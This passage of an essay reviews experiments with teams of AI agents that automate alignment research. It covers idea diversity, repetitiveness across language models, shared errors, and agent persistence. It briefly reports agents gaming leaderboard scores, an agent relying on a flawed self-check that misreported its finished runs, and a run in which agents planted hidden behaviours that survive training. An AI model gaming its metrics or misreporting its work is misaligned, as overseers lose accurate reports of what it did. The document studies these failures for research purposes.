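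Several quite different methods worked. One kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted patterns inside the larger model, and scored 0.75. Another estimated when the small model was likely to be wrong, corrected its labels, and scored 0.78. A third began with the examples the small model was most confident about and scored 0.68. The copies succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

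### Shannon entropy as a measure of variety

To see how widely the copies were searching, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families. These included data filtering, ensembles (which combine several models) and self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has produced itself. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's ideas at each moment,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

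where *p*ᵢ is the share of copies working in family *i*. The unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when all the copies work in one family, and it would reach its maximum of log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits if they spread evenly over all eleven.

Nine copies in nine different families have an entropy of 3.17 bits. If five of them work on self-training and two on each of two other families, the entropy falls to 1.44 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would produce the same value, which is 2.7 in the second case.

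Entropy depends on how broadly someone defines the families. Two data-filtering methods may have little in common but still count as the same choice. Entropy at a single moment also doesn't show whether copies switch families over time. It stays high if nine copies each spend a week stuck in a different family, and it is zero at every step if the whole team moves together through all eleven.

### What the assigned directions changed

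Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine copies. They gave each copy in one team a different, loosely stated research direction and gave the other team none. The undirected copies soon concentrated on a few families of approaches, particularly self-training. The directed copies stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic, the undirected team still reached almost three times the human result, or a little under 0.7. If so, relying on the model's default ideas lowered the team's score by almost 0.3.

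The experimenters built variety into the directed team at the start, so the more informative result is that the variety lasted. The copies could read one another's findings and borrow one another's code, yet they didn't all move to the leading approach. Sharing results therefore does not always make copies converge.

The main weakness is that the experiment had only one team of each kind. The confidence bands on the entropy curves come from resampling the copies within each team, so they don't show how differently a second team of the same kind might have behaved.

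Wen and colleagues also learned lessons during development that they did not test at full scale. In one trial, having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began led to much worse progress than using loose directions. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only reduced the imbalance. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and copies committed to them wasted computing time that they could have spent on other work after the first bad results.

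Copies also did worse under a fixed workflow, in which they had to go from proposal to plan, code and full training in that order, than with no prescribed steps. Without prescribed steps, they first ran a small test of whatever assumption an idea depended on. Wen and colleagues also caution against evolutionary search, in which a program picks ideas to modify by their scores alone. Such a program can force variety, but it may abandon a whole direction because one run had a bad setting. A copy that reads the training logs can find the bad setting and try again.

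Copies made the best use of one another's findings when each copy had all the findings as files in its own workspace. Keyword search helped less, because a copy could find only what it already knew to look for.

### Did the discoveries work elsewhere?

Anthropic reports that the best method from the chat task also scored 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on math but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues then adapted the label-correcting method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

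Wen and colleagues suspect that their own adaptation was at fault, because it measured which reply Claude preferred by having it choose a single letter, A or B. One trial of one method can't show that the copies' ideas fail at production scale. But they also observed that the copies tend to exploit features of the specific data and models they work with. Some of the ideas that look useful may therefore only exploit peculiarities of the test, and the copies could keep finding more of them without helping anyone supervise a stronger model.

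### Five copies on each of ten failures

Chen and colleagues had copies of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, work on ten alignment failures. These included sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A team of five copies worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Before they began, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a survey of known methods. In each round, a copy started a fresh session, read the survey and the leaderboard, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. The ten teams proposed 1,601 methods.

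Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third scores 26%, whereas the ordinary average would be 42%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. Methods that seriously damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

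The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its success is measured). The leading methods also improved results on benchmarks the copies had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

Chen and colleagues had more success with a production model than the April study did. An AAR running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Training on its best data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The AAR worked directly on the model it was meant to improve, so it did not have to transfer a method from a small model. The audit covered only the ten failures, not the model's alignment as a whole.

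### One favourite method for most failures

The teams' proposals were very similar. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown, a single type of training accounted for at least 88% of proposals for seven of the ten failures, so the 98% figure for sycophancy was not unusual. For power seeking, 95% of proposals used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The copies' favourite method differed from one failure to another, and Chen and colleagues attribute their agreement on each failure to the dominant literature on it. This suggests that the copies tend to adopt whatever method is already prominent, as many people would, rather than apply the same method to every problem. On deception, the best human proposal and the copies' best method both centred on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

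An experiment on sycophancy suggests that the copies had good reason to stay with their favourite technique. Chen and colleagues started new teams that were allowed fewer techniques. One team could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It was free to build any examples and tried more methods than any other team, but never closed more than 4.5% of the gap. Another team could also use self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself assigns to each word, and it closed 18.7% of the gap. Without restrictions, the copies closed 26.4%.

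The fine-tuning team's results are the closest example of what happens when a research area has few useful ideas left. Over 150 attempts achieved very little, while one additional technique quadrupled the best result. Each restriction had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain. Counting types of training can mislead, because the copies made real improvements within what looks like one approach. In the sycophancy team's favourite type, 74% of methods also adjusted the model's internal activity, usually to produce better answers for it to learn from.

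On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the copies mostly used supervised fine-tuning at first, then switched to preference optimisation around halfway through, once it performed better. This is evidence that they don't get firmly stuck on their first approach, at least when a leaderboard shows that another method scores higher. Both methods were standard, so the switch doesn't show that the copies would have found a good alternative missing from the literature.

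### Did narrow teams do worse?

Chen and colleagues also measured variety with Shannon entropy, calculated over a moving window of 41 proposals. They drew up a separate list of seven to ten families for each failure, so a team could look uniform by type of training and still be fairly varied by this measure. Entropy averaged about half its maximum and declined slightly during the runs, while the best scores kept rising. They conclude that how broadly the copies explored did not correlate with how well they performed.

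This is weak evidence that variety doesn't matter, because the best score so far can only stay the same or rise, whatever happens to variety. The teams also reached about 80% of their final scores in the first quarter of the run, when their ideas were slightly more varied. This could be because variety helps or because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Separating these explanations requires changing the variety of ideas and measuring the effect on scores.

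Chen and colleagues compared the copies with people in two ways. In the first, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The copies' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while each team of copies kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) call the human methods "one-shot" in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a more cautiously worded version of the same study.

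The more useful comparison is between 30 new runs that each started from one human idea and 30 runs in which the copies chose their own direction. In the first group, the copies had to implement the human idea faithfully before changing or abandoning it. Both groups performed about equally, so a person's choice of starting point added nothing measurable. The result does not show that copies can do without human ideas, because every team read a survey of human research.

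In those runs, all five copies in a team had the same human idea. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also gave each copy in a team a different one. They ran seven teams with different ideas, seven with one shared idea and seven with no human idea.

| Starting point | Entropy early in the run | Entropy in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Five different human ideas | 1.9 bits | About 0.4 bits |
| One shared human idea | 1.5 bits | About 0.4 bits |

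The teams without human ideas also ended with an entropy near 0.4 bits, roughly what a team has when ten of its last eleven proposals come from one family. The maximum was 3 bits, for eight equally used families. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 proposals, or four per copy. The three kinds of team had similar scores throughout, and those without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

This result limits what a lab can expect from assigning directions to copies. If each copy abandons its direction after four attempts, the lab has varied only where the copies start, so it has not tested a search that stays varied.

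### Forcing the copies to be original

In the second test, Chen and colleagues pushed the copies to vary their ideas throughout the run. Another Claude model searched the literature and rated, from 1 to 100, how surprising a researcher would find each proposal. Copies could test only proposals that scored above 60, but they could resubmit as often as they liked.

| Failure | Surprise of the winning method, without and with the filter | Share of the gap closed, without and with the filter |
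|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 and 64 | 23% and 34% |
| Power seeking | 42 and 66 | 41% and 41% |

The filter almost guarantees the higher surprise ratings. The more important results are that the copies could produce ideas that passed it and that these ideas worked at least as well on the benchmarks. The model's usual proposals are therefore a poor guide to the full range of ideas it can produce.

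The results were mixed on Petri, a tool that uses a language model to test another model's behaviour in invented conversations. The novel method for power seeking made the model much safer than the ordinary winner did. The novel method for sycophancy had a higher benchmark score than the ordinary winner, but it did worse on Petri and barely improved on the untrained model. Chance could explain much of this, because there was only one filtered run per failure.

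The filter also relies on a Claude model to determine what counts as surprising. It could pass an idea that is rare in human research but typical of Claude, or reject one that is new to Claude but looks like a standard method. Chen and colleagues report that, without the filter, typical proposals from the copies had an average surprise rating of 33, compared with 42 for the human ideas. Human researchers may therefore still add some variety, even though starting from their ideas did not raise scores.

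### What sharing contributed

Removing the forum and leaderboard lowered the share of the gap closed on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%. If reading one another's results mainly made the copies imitate each other, the share should have risen. In another pair of runs, both without internet access, a literature survey raised the share from 20.7% to 29.4%.

Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and found that repeating a condition could change the result by more than the differences between conditions. These figures are therefore only weak evidence that sharing and a survey are useful. The novelty filter's 11-point gain on sycophancy is similarly uncertain, since the differences between these conditions were as large as 12 points.

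### Teams that competed on a leaderboard

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has run similar experiments with teams of four to six Claude agents. The agents could read one another's work, and typically submitted a couple of hundred findings over about 16 hours. A leaderboard ranked each submission by a measure the agents could not see directly.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, without making it less coherent. The team's results improved steadily, and the human researcher thought that all the agents had stayed focused. A closer look showed that one agent had dropped its own run to copy a competitor. This might have been sensible for that agent, but the team lost one of its few separate lines of work, and the loss wasn't visible in the rising score.

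In another run, agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model that would survive further training. Their first methods immediately achieved the highest possible score on the leaderboard, so the agents devised harder tests themselves and used them to improve their methods. Arcadia Impact considers this its most successful run by far. A team can still have useful ideas after reaching the maximum score, but it needs some way to notice that the old test has become too easy.

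When Arcadia Impact repeated this run with one fewer agent, the new team hadn't seen the first team's work, but it also decided the test was too easy, built stronger tests and tried similar strategies.

The third task was to find evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and to write a blog post about it. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. Arcadia Impact later repeated the task with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Claude Fable 5. Both teams examined Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, and their main evidence was the share of its code changes that Claude had written, though no one had suggested this. Two models from one company can evidently share quite specific ideas, so replacing one with the other may bring less variety than a lab expects.

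One agent on this task began gathering new data from a research forum after it restarted with an empty conversation history. The restart removed its attachment to its recent work, but the leaderboard still influenced it, and it went back to chasing its score when it later lost first place. Some agents gamed their scores on this task and on the linked-concepts task, as some did in both Anthropic studies, so a rising score does not always mean real progress.

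These are case studies, and Arcadia Impact's judgements of which runs went well are partly subjective. The case studies are most useful as examples of what can be missed by looking only at whether a score is rising or flat.

### Why the studies may disagree

The simplest explanation for the disagreement between Anthropic's studies is that their tasks differed. In the April study, the published methods scored only 0.23 and the undirected team's favourites scored less than 0.7, while other families of methods contained much better ones, so leaving the default approach could raise scores a lot. In the August study, the literature already offered a good method for most failures, and refining it worked well. In that situation, a varied team may spend much of its time confirming that the alternatives are worse.

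The directions also differed. Wen and colleagues gave their copies loose suggestions, such as using interpretability tools, which left plenty to work out. Chen and colleagues gave them complete proposals from other people. A copy can test a complete proposal in a few rounds and drop it if it trails the leader, but a loose direction is harder to finish or refute. Like Chen and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found that specific ideas written in advance worked badly.

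The survey may have reduced the need for directions in the August study, because it gave every copy a broad range of methods at the start, including some the copy might not have thought of unprompted. But all five copies read the same survey, which could also have led them to favour the same method.

Fresh sessions are another possible reason. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studied long runs of AI agents on 13 research and engineering tasks, none of them about alignment. It found that an agent tends to stay in one "idea basin", a small region of similar solutions. On 11 of the tasks, clearing the agent's conversation history while keeping its files raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The copies in Chen and colleagues' study began every round with an empty history, so they may have needed less outside help to leave a poor approach. But fresh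 sessions did not keep those teams varied, presumably because the survey, the memory files and the leaderboard stayed the same.

The newer model, Opus 4.8, may also have better default ideas and pick a good method without the direction that Opus 4.6 needed, but neither study ran both models on the same task.

Finally, chance could explain much of the April result. When Cai and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem, its final best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and large gaps remained even after much more computing. A team of nine should vary less than a single agent, because one lucky copy can raise the whole team's result, but comparing one directed team with one undirected team still can't rule out luck. Chen and colleagues' jailbreak test is less vulnerable to luck because it used seven teams of each kind, but it covers only one failure.

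Cai and colleagues' eight runs also ended in five different basins, though all used the same model and instructions. The runs could not see one another's results. Random early differences may therefore produce more variety among isolated copies than among copies that share a forum. If so, sharing may have contributed to the undirected team's narrowing in April. No experiment has yet compared isolated and connected copies on both variety and final score.

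The task and the form of the directions seem to me the most plausible explanations, because they fit the details of both studies.

### How close did the copies come to running out?

The longest runs in either study lasted a week. Chen and colleagues had twelve copies of Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights, and another twelve work on a model with 72 billion. The scores below combine the shares of the safety gap closed on all ten failures.

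| Time | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| End of first day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| Third day | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| End of the week | 21.6 | 38.7 |

The team on the larger model found its best method 80 hours before the end, and none of its next 112 submissions did better. A wait this long is not unusual in a random search. If all 227 submissions had been random draws from an unchanging pool of methods, the best would have been equally likely to appear at any point, so the chance of finding it among the first 115 would have been 51%. The wait suggests that the copies had stopped learning how to improve, but not that they had run out of better methods to find.

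The rules also blocked some of the remaining gains. On the smaller model, one submission scored 48.0, more than twice the best accepted score, but it was rejected because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues point out that another method might achieve similar safety without the extra refusals. The copies hadn't found one by the end of the week, and no one tested whether a different model or human researchers could.

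Leaderboard scores can also keep rising after useful progress has stopped. On deception, the method in the middle of the leaderboard did as well on the Petri audit as the winner, within the margin of error. On prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or tool output take over a model, the middle method improved the audit score by 6.2 points over the untrained model, and the winner added only another 0.4. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these failures, so they treat the pattern as an open question.

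Relying on a single benchmark makes the problem worse. In another test, three teams of eight copies each tried to improve their scores on one jailbreak benchmark. Every team succeeded, but its best method made almost no difference, on average, to three other measures. A lab that saw only the benchmark score would think the niche was still productive.

Neither study followed copies through months of work, or kept them in one niche until they stopped making progress and then checked what a different researcher could still find there. Both relied on tasks that a program can score, so they provide little evidence about research whose value is hard to check. Even the week-long runs were small compared with plans for automated research. Twelve copies working for seven days put in about 2,000 hours, which a thousand copies would match in two hours.

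## How much language models repeat themselves and persist in failing approaches

The Anthropic teams worked on a few kinds of task for at most a week. Other studies cover many more prompts, models and runs, though few concern alignment. They provide evidence on how soon a model starts repeating its ideas and whether it drops an approach at the right time.

### The same answer from many models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means practically the same text, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same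 request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese family wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

These scores make the models look more repetitive than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to one request share a topic, a length and a style. When they compared answers that contained different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so these shared features don't fully explain the high scores. Nobody knows how people would score. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure this, but suspected that most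 of their volunteers had used a language model.

Directly counting ideas avoids the problem. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river. Of the answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% did. The newer models also produced 36 other metaphors, most of them rarely. This pattern resembles the earlier example of random draws with unequal odds. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so these percentages are close to a worst case.

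### From metaphors to research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on a topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. Each batch contained fewer new ideas than the one before.

That model is now old, and the method may have overcounted duplicates because it discarded any idea judged too similar to an earlier one. If the test wrongly matched 1% of pairs of different ideas, and the errors were independent, a new idea compared with 200 earlier ones would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of being wrongly discarded. A small error rate per pair could therefore make a model appear to run out of new ideas when it hasn't.

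*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares newer agents with people. Within a research area, AI-generated ideas had a breadth of 0.554, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for the same number of human papers. This is much less alarming than 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000, although the two studies measure different things. Average breadth is little help in estimating how many ideas the ten-thousandth attempt would add.

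The same study suggests roughly how much variety a second model would add. The breadth between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes only about a third of the gap to human papers. Keeping the model but changing the software that runs the agent had about the same effect (0.572). A team of different models would probably still produce less varied ideas than human researchers do.

### Why preference training may narrow output

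After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from where it started. In the standard version of this method, the best possible result gives each answer *y* the probability

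π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/τ),

where π₀ is the original probability, *r* is the reward, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model originally proposes research ideas A and B equally often, and 55% of raters prefer A. The usual formula for turning preferences into rewards gives A a reward ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 higher than B's. With τ = 0.1, the trained model proposes A 88% of the time. With τ = 0.05, it proposes A 98% of the time, even though 45% of raters prefer B.

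Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in reward models, using 25 human judgements on each of many answers. The reward models matched people's judgements less well where tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A reward model that treats quality as a matter of consensus provides no incentive to keep answers that only a minority prefers.

When raters judge research ideas, they may also favour proposals that look sensible at first glance over ones that seem odd until somebody tries them. But preference training can't be the only cause of repetition. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model could learn to favour that comparison from human writing alone.

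### What prompting, sampling and training recover

The simplest way to get more variety is to make the model's word choices more random. Jiang and colleagues tried this with min-p, a method that filters out incoherent words, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

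Rewording the request works better, but its effect is limited. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to think of the metaphor most models would choose and avoid it. The answers then varied much more by the similarity-based measures. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The new prompts also produced twice as many answers that were too unclear to classify, so the count may have missed some ideas.

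Asking for several ideas at once may produce more of the rare ones. Some models in the metaphor test listed several options, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in those lists. For an AAR, this would mean asking it for a list of approaches and starting with one further down, such as the seventh.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested ways of generating product ideas. Giving the model varied personas and constraints increased diversity, but using an agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder greatly reduced diversity, to 0.575. Diversity was 0.739 when a person chose the problem and the AI found the solution. People without AI produced the most diverse ideas.

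Developers can also train for variety. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports training a small open model to propose original research. The model's coverage of seven kinds of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 means equal use of all seven, a gain of about 1.4 kinds. Narrowness therefore results partly from how developers have chosen to train models, and a future AAR need not be as narrow.

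### When different models make the same mistake

A mixed team helps with checking results only if its models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models often make the same mistakes. The overlap was larger between models that share a developer or basic design, and between more accurate models. The strongest models, which a lab would most want to combine, may therefore be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

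In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

That last figure overstates how well a mixed team of models would do where a test can pick out the right answer. If fifteen people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time. Research problems rarely come with four options, so agreement on the same wrong answer is the more informative result.

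When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the answer key may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. All 37 gave the same answer to one of these questions, and 36 gave the same answer to each of six others. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

Shared errors make a second reviewer less useful. Suppose a model misses 10% of the flawed results it checks. If a second model also misses 10%, and its errors are independent of the first model's, only 1% of flawed results get past both. If the second model instead misses half of the flawed results that the first one missed, 5% get past both. Adding a different model is still worthwhile in that case, but it helps much less than its 10% miss rate would suggest.

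### Does variety help a research agent?

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, tested whether more varied ideas lead to better results. They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions in which an agent wins a medal if it does well enough against past human entrants. In about 11,000 runs, they recorded which types of model the agent planned to train in its first five ideas and used Shannon entropy to measure how varied those types were. Agents with more varied plans won more medals. However, agents using stronger language models planned 3.5 types on average, compared with 2.8 for those using weaker ones, so the correlation could arise because better language models both win more medals and produce more varied plans.

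The researchers therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions, using the same language model throughout. They told the ordinary agents to vary their ideas and the other agents to keep their ideas similar. The agents told to keep their ideas similar used no more than two types of model on 70% of tasks, compared with 40% for the ordinary agents. Their share of medals was 6.9 percentage points lower than the ordinary agents' under one search procedure and 8.4 points lower under another.

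About half of the fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also had other approaches to try.

Variety helped partly by protecting against failed implementations, and this benefit should shrink as agents improve. If an agent has a 70% chance of implementing each idea, five independent ideas give it a 99.8% chance of at least one working program, whereas five versions of one idea that succeed or fail together give it 70%. At 98% reliability, variety can raise that chance by at most two percentage points. The experiment used DeepSeek R1, which is far behind today's agents, so the remaining fall of about four points is the better guide to what variety adds now, though it may also be out of date.

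*FML-bench* (2025) also reports that agents that explored more widely tended to do better, but this is a correlation. These results don't necessarily conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that variety and scores were unrelated. Audran-Reiss and colleagues made agents less varied than they would normally be, while Chen and colleagues mostly compared teams at or above the models' usual level of variety. Going from three ideas to one may lower scores much more than going from five to six raises them.

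How much copies differ also depends on how hard the task is. Cai and colleagues gave three small open models logic puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables and ran each model repeatedly. A model's runs scored nearly the same when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard for it, and differed most when it did about half as well as a good conventional solver. If the same is true of research, a lab that tests its copies on easy problems will underestimate how much they would differ on problems at the edge of their ability, though copies that score differently don't necessarily have different ideas.

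### Giving up early, then staying put

The clearest evidence on persistence in open-ended research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about how to control the personas that language models adopt. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

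The agents did not lack ideas, and their initial hypotheses struck the human authors as similar to what they had first tried themselves. But both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and never fundamentally changed course again. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer rejected draft after draft, often for the reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

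There were only two runs, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems, so they were not specific to one model or set of tools. Newer models may do better.

*Agon* (2026), which describes a large automated research system, reports that its agents would stop after one negative result, though a bug was the likelier explanation, or continue with the same method round after round despite mediocre results. They abandoned good ideas too soon and then stayed too long with the ones that were left, which is a different failure from the entrenchment of an ageing professor.

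Bayes' rule shows why one failure should seldom end a project. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right. A right idea fails its first test 70% of the time because of bugs and bad settings, and a wrong one fails 95% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the idea is right falls only to

(0.3 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 24%.

An ambitious idea that was worth trying at 30% is usually still worth a second test at 24%.

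One failure can also change an agent's later choices. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of one long-running project, the agent became cautious after its first bold idea failed. Each safe choice led to another, and the researchers believe the agent would not have recovered without outside prompting. They had more success with another problem, which was that most of the agent's hypotheses in the first phase of the project merely adjusted settings. After they required the agent to cite a paper for each hypothesis or label it a guess, the mix of proposals changed noticeably.

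Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether making agents persist would help. Six agents, running on models from three companies, worked on research questions from published papers without access to the web or the papers' findings. A supervising agent held each to a research direction it had chosen, and every 50 rounds the agents had to reconsider whether their work mattered. On one paper, about planning in a game-playing AI, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings. Without the supervisor and the reviews, they rediscovered 57.9%, and their projects were shorter.

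The experiment removed both measures together and had only three runs of each kind, so it can't show which measure mattered. But if entrenchment had been the agents' main problem, requiring them to persist would probably have done harm. Du and Chung describe a *streetlight effect*, in which agents drift towards questions that are easy to investigate and then argue that they are important.

Some evidence suggests that language models anchor on past work. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned money already spent. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), an agent running on Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check whether it had finished its experiments, but based the program on an incomplete schedule. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. The agent kept relying on the report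 in later reviews and never compared it with the original plan.

An agent can stay close to earlier work even when its conversation history is removed. On a shape-packing problem, Cai and colleagues started four agents with empty histories from the same set of files. Three kept almost exactly to the previous agent's solution. The fourth switched to a different kind of solution, a change about ten times larger than any ordinary step, and its run finished with a score of 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for uninterrupted runs. The other three may have changed little because they started from the old code, or because the model tends to favor that kind of solution.

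Agents are much better at dropping approaches when they have a score. *Organon* (2026) describes agents that tracked which kinds of attempt improved their scores. On one programming problem, combining two earlier solutions had improved the score in 23 of 32 attempts, while making a solution more robust had done so in none of five, so the agent shifted its effort towards combining solutions. On another problem, an agent corrected its own rule for choosing directions, which had favoured those that had only beaten weak early solutions.

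An agent that follows recent returns, like one that follows a leaderboard, may still drop a new approach before it produces good results. One of the *Organon* agents removed three exploratory directions that scored lower than its refinements. It may have been right, but it could not know from past returns what those directions would have produced with more work.

### The mathematics of 2026

Results in mathematics are strong evidence that the range of problems on which a model can make progress need not be small. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Later that month, models from both companies proved VP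 ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture which implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain easily described polynomials.

These results required more than routine use of known methods. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese news article *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks the work on VP ≠ VNP went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. The companies may have used different versions of their models for different problems, so the results may not show the range of problems that one set of weights can solve.

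The amount of human guidance varied widely. According to an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Faisal reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that Anthropic credits an internal version of Claude with finding the result, writing the 70-page paper and producing the formal proof. The company's researchers helped with the presentation. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster worked on another problem with Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year before a breakthrough in August.

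The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared less than four hours apart. Zhang reports that they share some ideas but differ at key steps, and Xinzhiyuan's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) also describes their routes as different. This is modest evidence that models from rival companies can approach a problem in different ways.

On July 23, 2026, two groups using the same model posted proofs of the same result about encryption that uses quantum states to prevent copying. The second proof came three hours and 18 minutes after the first, and both papers credited the model with the same central idea, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. Scientific American identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and adds that members of both groups had heard the question posed earlier that month. The copies were capable of original work, but the second added very little to the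 first.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker will distinguish from the failed attempts.

The proof-checking program Lean verifies every step of a proof, but deciding whether the formal statement means the same as the printed theorem still takes judgement. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Anthropic left that comparison to AI models, and that the reviewers were other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof. If the copies share a misreading, they could all miss it.

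The breadth of these results is compatible with the repetition in the earlier studies, because a model with only three good ideas about any one problem can still solve thousands of problems if three ideas are often enough. Copies could therefore stay productive for a long time if alignment research consists of many separate, well-posed problems. But if progress depends on one or two questions that need an approach the model almost never proposes, they could run out of ideas about those questions within hours.

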